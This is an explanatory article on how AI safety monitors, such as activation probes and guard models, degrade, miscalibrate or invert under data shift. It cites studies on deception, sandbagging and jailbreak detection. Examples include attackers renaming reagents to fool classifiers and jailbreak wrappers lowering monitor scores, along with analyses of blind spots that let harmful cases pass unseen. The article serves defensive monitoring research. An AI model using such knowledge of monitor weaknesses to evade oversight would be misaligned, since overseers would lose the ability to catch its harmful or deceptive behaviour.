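# Degraded, miscalibrated and inverted safety monitors: how to tell them apart when the data shift

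## What a monitor's score means and three ways it can fail

A safety monitor is a classifier that checks an AI system for danger. It takes in a prompt, a response, a series of actions or the system's internal activations, and gives each case a score, with higher scores meaning more danger. The operator uses the score to decide whether to block a response, call in a reviewer or, most often, let the case through. Developers build monitors from examples labelled harmful or benign, and use similar examples to choose the score that triggers an alarm. Real traffic rarely matches those examples for long, because users switch languages, attackers find new ways to disguise their requests, and developers replace the underlying model. A difference between the data used to develop a monitor and the data it now receives is called a distribution shift.

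A monitor can fail under a distribution shift in three ways. A degraded monitor's score tracks danger less well than it did, or not at all. A miscalibrated monitor still scores harmful cases above benign ones, but a given score no longer means what it did, so a threshold chosen last month now flags too many cases or too few. An inverted monitor scores harmful cases below benign ones, which researchers have observed in practice. Choosing a new threshold helps a miscalibrated monitor, but not one whose score no longer tracks danger at all. Reversing the score corrects an inverted monitor, but would make a sound one rank cases backwards. Operators therefore need to identify the failure before they choose a repair, and they can't do that from unlabelled traffic alone.

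### What monitors read and what their scores are for

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) drew on 25 expert interviews for a 2026 report on AI oversight, which examined five sources of signal: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before answering), its activations and circuits, memory architectures, and honesty training. Most monitors in the research literature read behaviour, reasoning text or activations. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors with access to the chain of thought beat those that read only actions. In *Telling FIBS* (2026), classifiers on activations beat every text monitor limited to actions and cost far less to run.

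A monitor can also miss harm when it lacks context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers who told Anthropic's models to refer to chemical reagents as food flavourings, which made the response look harmless to a classifier that read it without the prompt. Anthropic replaced its separate prompt and response classifiers with a single classifier that reads both together, and the rate at which hired attackers found serious vulnerabilities fell by about half.

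A probe is a small classifier, usually linear, trained on a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that a language model computes at each layer for each token (a word or word fragment). *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version. It multiplies the activations from one layer near the middle of the model by a learned list of weights, averages over all the tokens, adds a constant, and passes the result through the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The model computes its activations anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of running it. A guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a separate language model trained to label conversations safe or unsafe. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to do this, but running one about as capable as the monitored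 model on every conversation may double the cost of the service.

The simplest use of a score is to block an exchange. Anthropic's system refuses to continue when its classifiers flag an exchange, which happened 0.05% of the time in a trial on production traffic. A system can also use a score to decide which cases to escalate. An earlier two-stage version of Anthropic's system ran every exchange through a classifier that needed little compute, then sent about 10% to a more accurate one that needed more.

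The score also cleared the other 90%, which got no further review. Kramár and colleagues make this use explicit with two thresholds on one probe. The system clears a prompt that scores below the lower threshold, flags one that scores above the upper threshold, and sends everything in between to a Gemini model. When the system clears a prompt by mistake, nobody finds out. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system with more stages for the company's internal traffic: activation probes, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally people who respond.

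Scores also rank cases for audit. In AI control, the branch of safety research that plans for models working against their developers, a trusted monitor selects which actions people should inspect. If the auditors have time for fifty cases, they inspect the fifty with the highest scores and don't need a threshold.

Monitors can also be used during training. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring of training runs alongside monitoring of internal deployment. In *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), the interpretability company Goodfire built probes for reward hacking, where a model earns its training reward by cheating on the task. A developer who used a monitor's scores to discard training episodes or reduce the reward would pass the monitor's errors on to the next model.

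Blocking requires accurate high scores, clearing requires accurate low scores, and an audit queue requires only that the scores be in the right order. The same fault can therefore ruin one of these uses without affecting another.

### Ranking, thresholds and probabilities

The usual summary of a monitor's ranking is the AUROC, short for area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Draw one harmful case and one benign case at random. The AUROC is the probability that the harmful case scores higher, with ties counting half:

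AUROC = P(S₊ > S₋) + ½ P(S₊ = S₋)

where S₊ is the harmful case's score and S₋ the benign one's. A perfect ranking gives 1, coin-flipping gives 0.5, and anything below 0.5 means that the order runs backwards. The AUROC depends only on order, so stretching or shifting all the scores together leaves it alone.

A threshold's false-positive rate is the share of benign cases that score above it, and its recall is the share of harmful cases that do.

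In a simple example, a monitor's scores are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and their mean is −1 for benign cases and +1 for harmful ones. The difference between a random harmful score and a random benign one has mean 2 and standard deviation √2. The AUROC is the probability that the harmful score is higher, which is Φ(2/√2) = 0.921, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. If the operator allows false alarms on 1% of benign cases, the threshold is 2.326 standard deviations above the benign mean, at 1.326, and only 37% of harmful cases score that high.

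So an AUROC above 0.9 can go with a monitor that misses most of what it is there to catch. How many it misses depends on the shape of the upper tails, which the AUROC barely registers. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives an extreme case. A probe that predicted whether an AI agent would carry out instructions planted by an attacker had an AUROC of 0.922, practically the same as the bell-curve monitor. At a 5% false-positive rate the bell-curve monitor has a recall of 64%. Gao's probe, at a threshold set for 5%, caught none of 38 harmful cases. (The comparison is a little rough, because Gao computed the AUROC over single attempts by the agent and the detection rate over groups of ten attempts at the same task.)

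Grouping checks by task matters because alarms burden the operator per task, and a long task has many chances to set one off. If each of ten independent checks has a 5% false-positive rate, about 40% of harmless tasks will set off at least one alarm. Even at 1% per check, nearly 10% will.

A false-positive rate also depends on which benign cases it is measured on. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, report a probe that separates deceptive from honest responses with AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999, and that catches 95–99% of the deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. They measured the 1% on ordinary chat unrelated to deception. The probe might well flag honest answers more often in situations that invite a lie, and an operator who expects many such situations would want the false-positive rate measured on honest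 answers from them.

Calibration applies to scores meant to be probabilities. If a monitor is calibrated, then, for example, 80% of the cases it scores at 80% are harmful. The bell-curve monitor's raw score *s* is not a probability, but it can be converted to one. If harmful and benign cases are equally common, the two curves give log-odds of harm of 2*s*. The log-odds, or logit, of a probability *p* is log(*p*/(1−*p*)), which is zero at 50% and positive above that. A raw score of 0 therefore becomes 50%, and the alarm threshold of 1.326 becomes 93%.

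### How data shift

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by what changes and what stays the same. In a covariate shift, the inputs change, for example because more users write in Japanese, but the probability of harm given the input does not. *Optimal Stratified Allocation for Rare-Event Onset Forecasting in Dependent Sequences* (2026) contrasts this with a concept shift, in which the relation between input and label changes while the inputs may look ordinary. In a label shift, the share of harmful cases changes, but the distribution of inputs within each class, and therefore of scores, does not.

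Label shift is the mildest of these for a monitor. The AUROC, false-positive rate and recall don't change, because they describe harmful and benign cases separately. But as harmful cases become rarer, a smaller share of alarms is correct. For the bell-curve monitor, 97% of alarms are correct when harmful and benign cases are equally common, 27% when one case in a hundred is harmful, and fewer than 4% when one in a thousand is. The monitor still separates harmful from benign cases as well as before, but its stated probabilities are now far too high.

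Covariate shift can change what a monitor's score means. A score compresses the input into one number, so many different inputs share the same score. Suppose a monitor gives every detailed question about explosives a high score. In its training data, such questions came mostly from people posing as chemists. After a mining company signs up, they come mostly from engineers. No single question has become more or less dangerous, so this is a pure covariate shift in the inputs, but the probability of harm *at a given score* has fallen sharply. A fixed relation between input and label therefore doesn't guarantee a fixed relation between score and label, which is the only one the operator has.

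### Three failures in one equation

That relation between score and label is what an investigator wants to pin down. The standard tool for it comes from medical statistics, and *Assessing the Calibration of Subdistribution Hazard Models in Discrete Time* (2020) traces it to a 1958 paper by the statistician David Cox. Collect cases with known labels, write *p* for the monitor's stated probability of harm, and fit a logistic regression of the label on the logit of *p*:

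logit P(harmful) = *a* + *b* · logit(*p*)

A calibrated monitor has *a* = 0 and *b* = 1.

The intercept *a* measures the overall bias in the monitor's scores. When *b* is 1, a negative *a* means that the monitor overstates the danger at every score, and a positive *a* means that it understates it. (In the equation, a positive *a* puts the true probability above the stated one, though *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) mistakenly describes a positive intercept as over-confidence.) A label shift changes only *a*. If the bell-curve monitor moves from balanced data to data with one harmful case in a hundred, *a* falls from 0 to −4.6 and *b* stays at 1.

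The coefficient *b*, the recalibration slope, separates the three failures:

- With *b* near 0, the stated probability has no bearing on the real one. The monitor is uninformative, the end point of degradation.
- With *b* positive but the pair (*a*, *b*) away from (0, 1), higher scores still mean more danger, and the monitor is miscalibrated.
- With *b* negative, higher scores mean less danger, and the monitor is inverted.

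A slope between 0 and 1 means that the stated probabilities are too extreme, as *Diagnosis-based mortality prediction for intensive care unit patients via transfer learning* (2025) explains for hospital risk scores. A slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. Platt scaling corrects both errors by putting the fitted *a* and *b* back into the equation and using the resulting probabilities.

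Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) applied this test in *Measuring the Wrong Thing* to a monitor that reads a language model's attention patterns (how strongly the model links each token to the others). On data like its training data, the monitor ranked prompts almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.985, but its slope was only 0.54. Platt scaling on a slice of those data raised the slope to 1.02. The slope fell to about zero when the researchers encoded all the prompts, harmful and benign, in simple ciphers. It became negative on prompts translated into Japanese, partly, they think, because the translation had pushed all the prompts towards the same style. They point out that no recalibration that preserves the order of the scores can repair the cipher result or the Japanese one.

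The slope does not measure how much a monitor has degraded. If the bell-curve monitor's harmful scores slip from N(+1, 1) to N(0, 1), the AUROC falls to 0.76 and the slope to 0.5. If instead every score doubles, benign scores follow a bell curve around −2 and harmful ones around +2, each twice as wide as before. The slope is again 0.5, but the AUROC is still 0.921 because the ranking has not changed. Luo and colleagues met the opposite pattern on a collection of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), where their AUROC dropped from 0.985 to 0.850 while the slope hardly moved, from 0.54 to 0.51. Both measures are therefore needed, the AUROC to assess the ranking and the pair (*a*, *b*) to interpret the scores.

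The regression fits a straight line to the log-odds, but the true relationship may be curved. A model can therefore have an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 and be right on average, but still be wrong over parts of its range. For this reason, *Risk prediction models for discrete ordinal outcomes* (2021) calls an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 "weak calibration".

### The same monitor after four shifts

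In the bell-curve monitor described earlier, benign scores follow N(−1, 1), harmful scores follow N(+1, 1), and the alarm threshold is 1.326. Here the monitor also has a lower threshold of 0, and the operator clears cases that score below it without review. The operator keeps both thresholds fixed while the data shift in one of four ways.

(a) The scores of harmful cases drop to N(−1, 1), the same distribution as the benign scores. Perhaps attackers have found a way to remove every feature the monitor relied on.

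(b) Both classes rise by 1, to N(0, 1) and N(+2, 1). Longer conversations might do this, if length alone pushes scores up.

(c) Harmful cases fall further, to N(−3, 1), and benign cases stay put.

(d) The classes trade places, with benign cases at N(+1, 1) and harmful ones at N(−1, 1).

With harmful and benign cases equally common, the results are:

| Situation | AUROC | *a* | *b* | False positives | Recall | Harmful cases cleared unseen |
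|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 0.921 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 37% | 16% |
| (a) Uninformative | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1% | 1% | 84% |
| (b) Miscalibrated | 0.921 | −2 | 1 | 9.2% | 75% | 2% |
| (c) Quiet inversion | 0.079 | −4 | −1 | 1% | under 0.001% | 99.9% |
| (d) Noisy inversion | 0.079 | 0 | −1 | 37% | 1% | 84% |

Case (b) is the only one in which recall improves, but it also produces nine times as many false alarms. An item scored right at the threshold used to have a 93% chance of being harmful and now has a 66% chance. Raising the threshold by 1 restores the old performance exactly. An audit queue would have been unaffected, because the items are still ranked in the same order.

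Cases (c) and (d) have the same AUROC and the same slope, but the people on duty would experience them very differently. In (d), the noisy inversion, more than a third of benign cases set off the alarm. Users would complain, reviewers would be overwhelmed, and somebody would investigate within the day. In (c), the quiet inversion, benign cases score exactly as before, while harmful cases fall to the very bottom of the scale. If one case in a hundred is harmful, the share of traffic that raises an alarm drops from 1.4% to 1.0%, just as it would if the attackers had given up. Case (a) also gives 1.0%.

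The clearing threshold makes (c) worse than having no information. An uninformative monitor sends 16% of harmful cases to review or an alarm, the same share as for benign cases. A quietly inverted monitor sends only about one in a thousand, so a system that saves money by trusting low scores will clear almost all harmful cases.

An inverted score loses no information. Replacing each score *s* in case (d) with −*s* restores the original monitor, and in case (c), replacing it with −*s* − 2 restores both bell curves exactly. In general, reversing a score with an AUROC of *A* gives one with an AUROC of 1 − *A*, so 0.079 becomes 0.921. Jayabahu (2026) likewise concludes in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that a probe scoring below chance still ranks cases by something related to the label. An AUROC of 0.5 is worse than one of 0.079 in the sense that there may be no information left to recover.

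Flipping an inverted score helps only if one knows where the inversion holds. *Testing the Test* (2026) examines detectors that learn what normal images look like and score each new image by how far it departs from them. For these detectors, AUROC tends to fall below 0.5 when the abnormal images lie where normal images are densest and some normal images lie at the edges. Whether that happens depends on which class of abnormal image is tested, so the score direction that works for one class fails on another. Safety monitors have the same problem, since flipping a monitor's score because one new attack style has inverted it would put every old attack style at the bottom of the scale.

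### Inverted for which label, and in which population

"The monitor is inverted" is therefore an incomplete sentence. It needs a label and a population.

Jayabahu's experiment shows that the same scores can be inverted or healthy depending on the label. A language model plays a game in which it should tell an ally a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite. Jayabahu trained a probe to read the true bit from the model's activations, using only conversations with allies. In those conversations the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always the same, so the training data doesn't determine which of them the probe learns to follow. With a rival they are always opposites. In a model that had learned to deceive rivals every time, the probe's AUROC on rival conversations was 0.006 for the true bit, which is almost perfectly inverted. The same scores had an AUROC of 0.994 for the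 answer the game called for, which is almost perfect.

Luo and colleagues found a less artificial example of this. On prompts inside a jailbreak wrapper, their monitor separated harmful requests from benign ones with an AUROC of 0.803. Among the harmful requests alone, its AUROC for separating successful jailbreaks from failed ones was 0.220, which means it tended to score the failed ones higher. The monitor was somewhat degraded at detecting harmful intent but inverted at predicting which attacks would work. An operator who mainly cares about successful attacks could easily mistake good results on intent for evidence that the monitor predicts success.

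The population matters because an AUROC over mixed traffic can hide large differences between groups. Suppose half the traffic behaves as it did before the shift, with an AUROC of 0.921, and the other half has undergone the noisy inversion of case (d), with an AUROC of 0.079. The pooled AUROC is then exactly 0.5. An investigator who saw only that figure would conclude that the monitor was producing only noise and discard it, even though its scores keep nearly all their original information for anyone who knows which group a case belongs to.

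Mixing the healthy half with the quiet inversion of case (c) instead also gives a pooled AUROC of 0.5, but for a different reason. Benign scores now cluster around −1, and harmful scores form two clumps, one at +1 and one at −3. The relation between score and danger is U-shaped, so both very high and very low scores are suspicious. The fitted slope *b* is 0 because a straight line fitted to this U is flat. The score is still informative, even if we don't know which group each case belongs to. Raising an alarm on any score more than 2.576 above or below −1 catches 28% of harmful cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, while the ordinary threshold of 1.326 catches 19%. An AUROC of 0.5 and a slope of 0 therefore show that the score has no consistent direction, but we have to look at the whole curve to find out whether the score is informative.

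The simple average in these examples is partly a coincidence. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, stress that a pooled AUROC also compares harmful cases from one group with benign cases from another, and that these comparisons alone can lower it. In one of their constructions, a score ranks cases perfectly within every group but has a different general level in each, so across groups it mostly reflects which group a case came from. The pooled AUROC is 0.75 with two equal groups and 0.55 with ten. The score is not degraded or inverted in any group, but each group needs its own threshold.

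The pooled AUROC is most misleading when the inverted group is small, as it is likely to be when a new attack starts. The bell-curve monitor's pooled AUROC is 0.921 before any inversion. It falls to 0.84 if a tenth of the traffic has undergone the quiet inversion, but only to 0.913 if a hundredth has, and few evaluations would be large enough to detect that smaller drop. Within that hundredth, the operator is clearing 99.9% of the harmful cases without review.

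## Testing before deployment for a reversed ranking

If a monitor's ranking quietly inverts on 1% of its traffic, the operator is unlikely to notice from either the alarms or a pooled AUROC. The developer has a better chance of catching the problem before release, when labelled datasets are available for testing. Which datasets to use depends on what makes a ranking reverse.

### How a shortcut reverses a ranking

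A classifier trained in the ordinary way uses whatever features predict the label in its training data. Some of these are shortcuts, which correlate with the label in that data but have nothing to do with what the label means. The classifier loses a source of information if this correlation disappears in new data. If the correlation changes sign instead, the shortcut moves scores in the wrong direction, and a classifier that relies on it heavily enough ranks cases backwards.

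The standard demonstration is Colored MNIST, which Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) built in *Invariant Risk Minimization* from MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits. They put the digits 0–4 in one class and 5–9 in the other, then flipped a random quarter of the labels, so that even a classifier that recognised every digit would be right only 75% of the time. They then coloured each image red or green to match its label, but used the wrong colour for 20% of the images in one training set, 10% in a second and 90% in the test set. Colour alone therefore gives the right label about 85% of the time in training, more often than shape does, but only 10% of the time in the test.

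A neural network trained on both training sets together was right on 87.4% of the training images and 17.1% of the test images, where guessing would have given 50%. A network that saw the same images without colour got 73.5% and 73.0%. The shapes had not changed, and the first network could have used them. Arjovsky and colleagues also tried a training method that penalises a network when the best classifier for one training set differs from the best for the other. A network trained this way was right on 66.9% of the test images.

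*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) strips the problem down to two bits per image, one for shape and one for colour. The classifier that does best in training follows colour whenever the two bits disagree, and it is wrong on 90% of the reversed data. If it ranks images by the probability it assigns to them, its AUROC is 0.914 in training and 0.145 after the reversal. (The second figure is a little above 0.1 because shape still puts images of the same colour in the right order.)

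If a shortcut's correlation with harm reverses and nothing else changes, a monitor inverts when the shortcut contributed more than half of the gap between its mean scores for harmful and benign cases. For the bell-curve monitor, that gap is 2. Suppose that a feature that really indicates harm contributes 0.5 of it and a shortcut contributes 1.5. After the reversal, the gap becomes 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and the AUROC falls from 0.921 to Φ(−1/√2) = 0.24. If the contributions were swapped, the gap would shrink to 1 and the AUROC to 0.76, so the monitor would be degraded but not inverted. If they were equal, the monitor would become uninformative. All three versions perform identically before the shift, so even a very large test on held-out examples from the training distribution can't distinguish them.

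Language models have shortcuts of this kind too. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, studied probes that separate true statements from false ones. One shortcut for such a probe is to track how probable the text is. For statements of the form "The city of Paris is in France", truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model assigns to the text. With "not" inserted, the correlation is −0.63, because "France" is still the most likely country to follow "The city of Paris is not in". For statements about what Spanish words mean, the correlation is 0.95 without "not" and −0.89 with it.

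Marks and Tegmark then trained probes on text probability alone, using text that made no factual claims and ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes were accurate on the Spanish statements but did worse than chance on datasets where probable text tends to be false.

### Opposed directions in activation space

A simple linear probe takes the average activation on harmful cases, subtracts the average on benign cases, and scores each new case by how far it lies along the resulting direction. The same subtraction on a dataset with another kind of misbehaviour gives a second direction. If the angle between the two directions is under 90 degrees, the probe scores the second dataset's harmful cases higher on average than its benign ones. At 90 degrees the average scores are equal. Above 90 degrees the harmful cases score lower on average, so the probe is inverted on the second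 dataset even if it works very well on the first.

Marks and Tegmark found such a pair in the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2. Statements that one number is larger than another separated into true and false along one direction, and statements that one number is smaller than another separated along the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the two directions agreed. They attribute this to less capable models prominently representing some more superficial feature that correlates with truth in one dataset and with falsehood in the other. If they are right, opposed directions in a language model often arise through the same mechanism as in Colored MNIST.

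That suggests more capable models should be less prone to reversal, and some evidence supports this. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained probes on plain statements and tested them on the same facts in negated form, counting any AUROC above 0.5 as a success. The probes failed on all six topics in Llama-2-7B, but succeeded on four in Llama-3.1-8B and all six in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

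Even a 70-billion-parameter model can produce a badly inverted probe. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses a benchmark of lies that language models produced themselves. In the benchmark's hardest dataset, the model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question even though earlier tests showed that it does know. The benchmark's standard probe for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct has an AUROC of 0.12 on these lies. Al Zami and colleagues also rebuilt a published detector that compares the model's activations when it plays deceptive characters and when it plays honest ones. Its AUROC at the same layer was 0.148. The deceptive characters all lied by controlling what they disclosed, whereas 125 of the 139 lies in the dataset were claims of ignorance.

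Different kinds of deception may need different probes. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that the best single probe for all kinds of deception improved AUROC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind with hindsight improved it by 0.108. The larger gain requires knowing in advance which kind of deception to expect.

### The transfer matrix

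A transfer matrix exposes these reversals. The developer collects several labelled datasets that differ in ways real traffic might, such as the kind of misbehaviour, the format or the language. They then train a probe on each dataset and test every probe on all of them. Each row of the matrix is a training set and each column is a test set. The diagonal contains the ordinary held-out results, and the other cells contain the results of testing a probe on a dataset it wasn't trained on. A monitor that the developer can't retrain, such as a bought-in guard model, has only one row.

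The bell-curve monitor gives a small example. Suppose its developer trained it on dataset A, where a genuine feature contributes 0.5 of the gap and a shortcut contributes 1.5. Dataset B is the same except that the shortcut's correlation with harm runs the other way. Dataset C has no shortcut, but the genuine feature is twice as strong. If the two features vary independently, and the developer trains a probe on each dataset by the method of subtracting averages, the AUROCs are:

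| Trained on | Tested on A | Tested on B | Tested on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.92 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 |

Two of the six transfers are inverted and none is close to the average of 0.59, which on its own would suggest weak but positive transfer everywhere. Reports should therefore give the result for each cell of a transfer matrix. A pooled AUROC over mixed traffic can mislead for the same reason.

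The example also shows that a developer who finds a reversed cell can train a probe on both datasets. A probe trained on A and B together doesn't rely on the shortcut, because the shortcut's contributions cancel. It scores 0.76 on both A and B, and 0.92 on C. Marks and Tegmark saw a similar benefit in practice when adding the opposite statements to a probe's training data improved its average accuracy on other datasets.

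The sign of the score has to be settled before anyone looks at the transfers. Some evaluation code picks whichever orientation gives the higher AUROC, which would turn every 0.24 in the table into 0.76 and hide the problem completely. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, avoided this by fixing the direction of each probe's score on the original training data before testing it on 450 new pairs of requests. Each pair contained a harmful request and a legitimate one on the same topic, in similar wording, so that topic could do little to separate them. Besides the AUROC, Schwarz counted how many pairs each probe put in the right order, how many in the wrong order and how many it tied. (The rankings weakened without reversing.)

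The rules for summarising results can also hide an inversion. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) calls a transfer "near chance" if its confidence interval includes 0.5 or its AUROC is below 0.60. According to its appendix, this includes detectors whose whole interval lies below 0.5. An operator who reads "near chance" would expect the monitor to be uninformative, but it might reliably rate the worst cases as safe.

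Detecting a severe inversion doesn't take much data. With 25 harmful and 25 benign cases, an uninformative monitor would have an AUROC between about 0.34 and 0.66 in 95% of samples, so 0.24 would be well below the range expected by chance. Large matrices produce some false discoveries, however. If all the transfers were uninformative, we would expect about one to fall significantly below 0.5 by chance in a 30-cell matrix, and nine or ten in a 380-cell matrix.

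*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested a compliance detector on every ordered pair of 20 domains, using a one-billion-parameter model. None of the 380 transfers reversed the ranking. The lowest AUROC was 0.79, and the average was 0.943, only slightly below the 0.952 within domains. So probes do not usually reverse the ranking on new data, at least when only the domain changes.

A matrix can only reveal reversals that one of its datasets contains. In Colored MNIST, colour matches the label on 80% of the images in one training set and 90% in the other. A classifier that follows colour would pass the test in both directions, and a developer with only those two datasets would have no warning of the 17.1% accuracy on the test set. Adding more datasets collected in the same way wouldn't help, but the developer could build one in which a suspected shortcut runs against the label, for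 example with honest answers that sound evasive and lies that sound frank.

High scores in the matrix need checking too. After their detector failed on denials of knowledge, Al Zami and colleagues added ten new characters, four of whom deny things they know. The detector then ranked those lies better, but mainly because it now responded to the wording of a denial. In that dataset, checking whether a reply denies knowledge gives an AUROC of 0.916 without using any activations. The researchers therefore kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were true. At the model's middle layer, none of the detectors built from characters ranked these replies better than random directions might have. A simple rule that reads only the text is a useful comparison for every cell in a matrix, because a probe that can't beat it may have learned only what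 the rule already detects.

### Reversals between deception datasets

In August 2026 a researcher outside Apollo Research, which developed the deception probe of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, published a transfer matrix built on Apollo's data. The researcher first recalculated Apollo's nine published AUROCs from its released scores and matched them exactly. The new experiment used five smaller Llama and Gemma models, with 1 to 9 billion parameters, and three of Apollo's datasets: 287 roleplaying dialogues, 171 about insider trading, and 932 in which a model may be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test).

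The probes had average AUROCs between 0.88 and 0.91, depending on the model, on held-out examples from their own datasets. Over the 30 transfers, six for each model, the mean was 0.468. That is close to the 0.5 expected of uninformative probes, but the transfer from roleplaying to sandbagging reversed the ranking in all five models, with AUROCs of 0.157, 0.186, 0.205, 0.221 and 0.273. The other 25 transfers averaged 0.52, and only six of them were below 0.5.

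All five figures are at least 14 standard errors below 0.5, so sampling error can't explain them. The agreement among the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because all five processed the same dialogues. Some peculiarity of those dialogues could reverse the probe's ranking for every model.

The experiment doesn't identify the cause of the reversal, and there are other reasons for caution. Apollo's 70-billion-parameter model wrote all the responses, and the small models only read them. Their activations therefore reflect how a model processes another model's lie, which may differ from what happens when it lies itself. The datasets also differ in format, since the roleplaying responses are free conversation and the sandbagging ones are answers to multiple-choice questions. Within the sandbagging data, even the smallest model's probe had an AUROC of at least 0.99, which is suspiciously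 high and may mean that a superficial feature distinguishes the classes.

A change of format is not enough by itself to reverse a probe's ranking. In *Rift* (2026), probes trained on lies from roleplay and tested on lies from a bluffing game, or vice versa, had a mean AUROC of 0.873 when the models came from the same family.

The choice of layer may matter more. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, also trained on Apollo's roleplaying data and tested on its sandbagging data, using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one of the five models in the replication. Their AUROC was 0.606, compared with 0.157 in the replication. They took activations from layer 15 of 32, near the middle of the model, while the replication followed Apollo and took them from about 27.5% of the way through. The two experiments also differed in other details, such as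 how they scaled the activations, so this comparison can't show that the layer caused the difference in AUROC.

However, two other results fit the same pattern. The inverted probe that Al Zami and colleagues describe used layer 20 of 80, and a probe trained in the same way at the middle layer ranked the same lies well, though it still caught none of them at the benchmark's threshold. Marks and Tegmark saw the change within a single model. In the early layers of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and agreed in later layers. Early layers may mostly represent surface features, whose correlation with truth is more likely to reverse between datasets. A developer can check by repeating the matrix at several depths, which takes little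 extra work once the datasets exist.

A probe in the middle of the model can also reverse its ranking. At layer 15, Yoo and Skapars also restricted their probe to the activation components that a probe trained on sandbagging data weighted most heavily. They still fitted the restricted probe's weights on roleplaying data, and it performed below chance on sandbagging.

Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, tested the layer explanation on Google's Gemma 3 models. Probes with AUROCs of at least 0.998 on their own data did far worse on other deception datasets, where the lowest AUROC was 0.147. Kumar then retrained the probes for the two largest models on their original data, at the layer that worked best for the new dataset. This made transfer slightly worse overall, by 0.048 for the 12-billion-parameter model and 0.028 for the 27-billion-parameter one. Kumar concludes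 that different kinds of deception really have different geometry. But the original probes for these two models were already near the middle, at layer 23 of 48 and layer 27 of 62, so the experiment doesn't show whether shallower layers are more prone to reversal.

A change of style was enough to make the same probes fail. Kumar trained them on answers to factual questions in a neutral style and tested them in eight others, including pirate, Shakespearean and sarcastic. The mean AUROC was 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.485 for the 27-billion-parameter one. The probes did worse on the larger model, the opposite of what Bao and colleagues found with negation. Because the 0.485 is an average over eight styles, the probe could have been uninformative in all of them, or it could have ranked answers correctly in some and in reverse in others.

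Adding four of the styles to the training data raised the mean AUROC on the other four to 0.979 for the smaller model and 0.983 for the larger. The activations already contained the information the probes needed, but the narrow training data had let the probes rely on features that stopped being predictive when the style changed. This is encouraging for developers who can anticipate how traffic will vary. It doesn't show that varied styles would also improve transfer from one kind of deception to another, because the new styles were still paired with the same sort of question.

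Kumar's "deceptive" examples came from a model instructed to lie, but in 29–41% of them it may not have lied, because models sometimes give the right answer anyway. A probe that ranks these examples perfectly is detecting the instruction, and could be much worse at detecting false answers.

### Validated on intent, used for outcome

A monitor can also rank cases in reverse without any shift in the data, if the developer validates it on one label and the operator uses it to predict another. Luo and colleagues measured the harm this does in use, with the attention-based monitor that ranks successful jailbreaks below failed ones.

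Luo and colleagues took 100 harmful and 100 benign requests, wrote each in a plain version and in one with a jailbreak wrapper, and gave them all to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A guard model judged whether the responses were harmful. The wrappers raised the number of harmful responses to the harmful requests from 5 to 27. They also made harmful requests harder for the monitor to tell from benign ones, lowering its AUROC for harmful intent from 0.936 to 0.803. The AUROC of 0.220 for success rests on only those 27 cases, but its 95% confidence interval, from 0.109 to 0.343, is well below 0.5.

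They then used the score as a filter, with a threshold meant to block 5% of benign prompts (it blocked 5.7%). The filter stopped 31 of the 73 wrapped harmful requests that would have failed anyway (42.5%) and 4 of the 27 that would have succeeded (14.8%). As a result, 35% of the wrapped harmful requests that got through produced a harmful response, compared with 27% of all such requests before filtering.

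The filter still reduced the number of harmful responses from 27 to 23, and it stopped 2.6 times as many successful attacks as random blocking would have while blocking the same share of benign prompts. It outperformed random blocking because the ranking is reversed only among harmful requests, and most successful attacks still score higher than most benign prompts. The reversal would do more damage in an audit queue, where reviewers who started from the highest scores would spend much of their time on failed attacks.

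Luo and colleagues also estimate that the reversed ranking accounts for 24% of the leakage at the 5% threshold and 53% at a 10% threshold. At the 5% threshold, 53% of the leakage consists of attacks that the monitor would have missed even without a wrapper, and the remaining 23% comes from the wrappers lowering scores in general.

Is this an inversion under distribution shift, or the wrong label? Mostly the wrong label. On the wrapped prompts, the monitor still ranks harmful intent correctly, which is what its developers trained it to do. And its ranking of successes is already reversed on the plain prompts, with an AUROC of 0.128, so the wrappers can't have caused the reversal. (Only about five plain requests succeeded, but the confidence interval stops at 0.259.)

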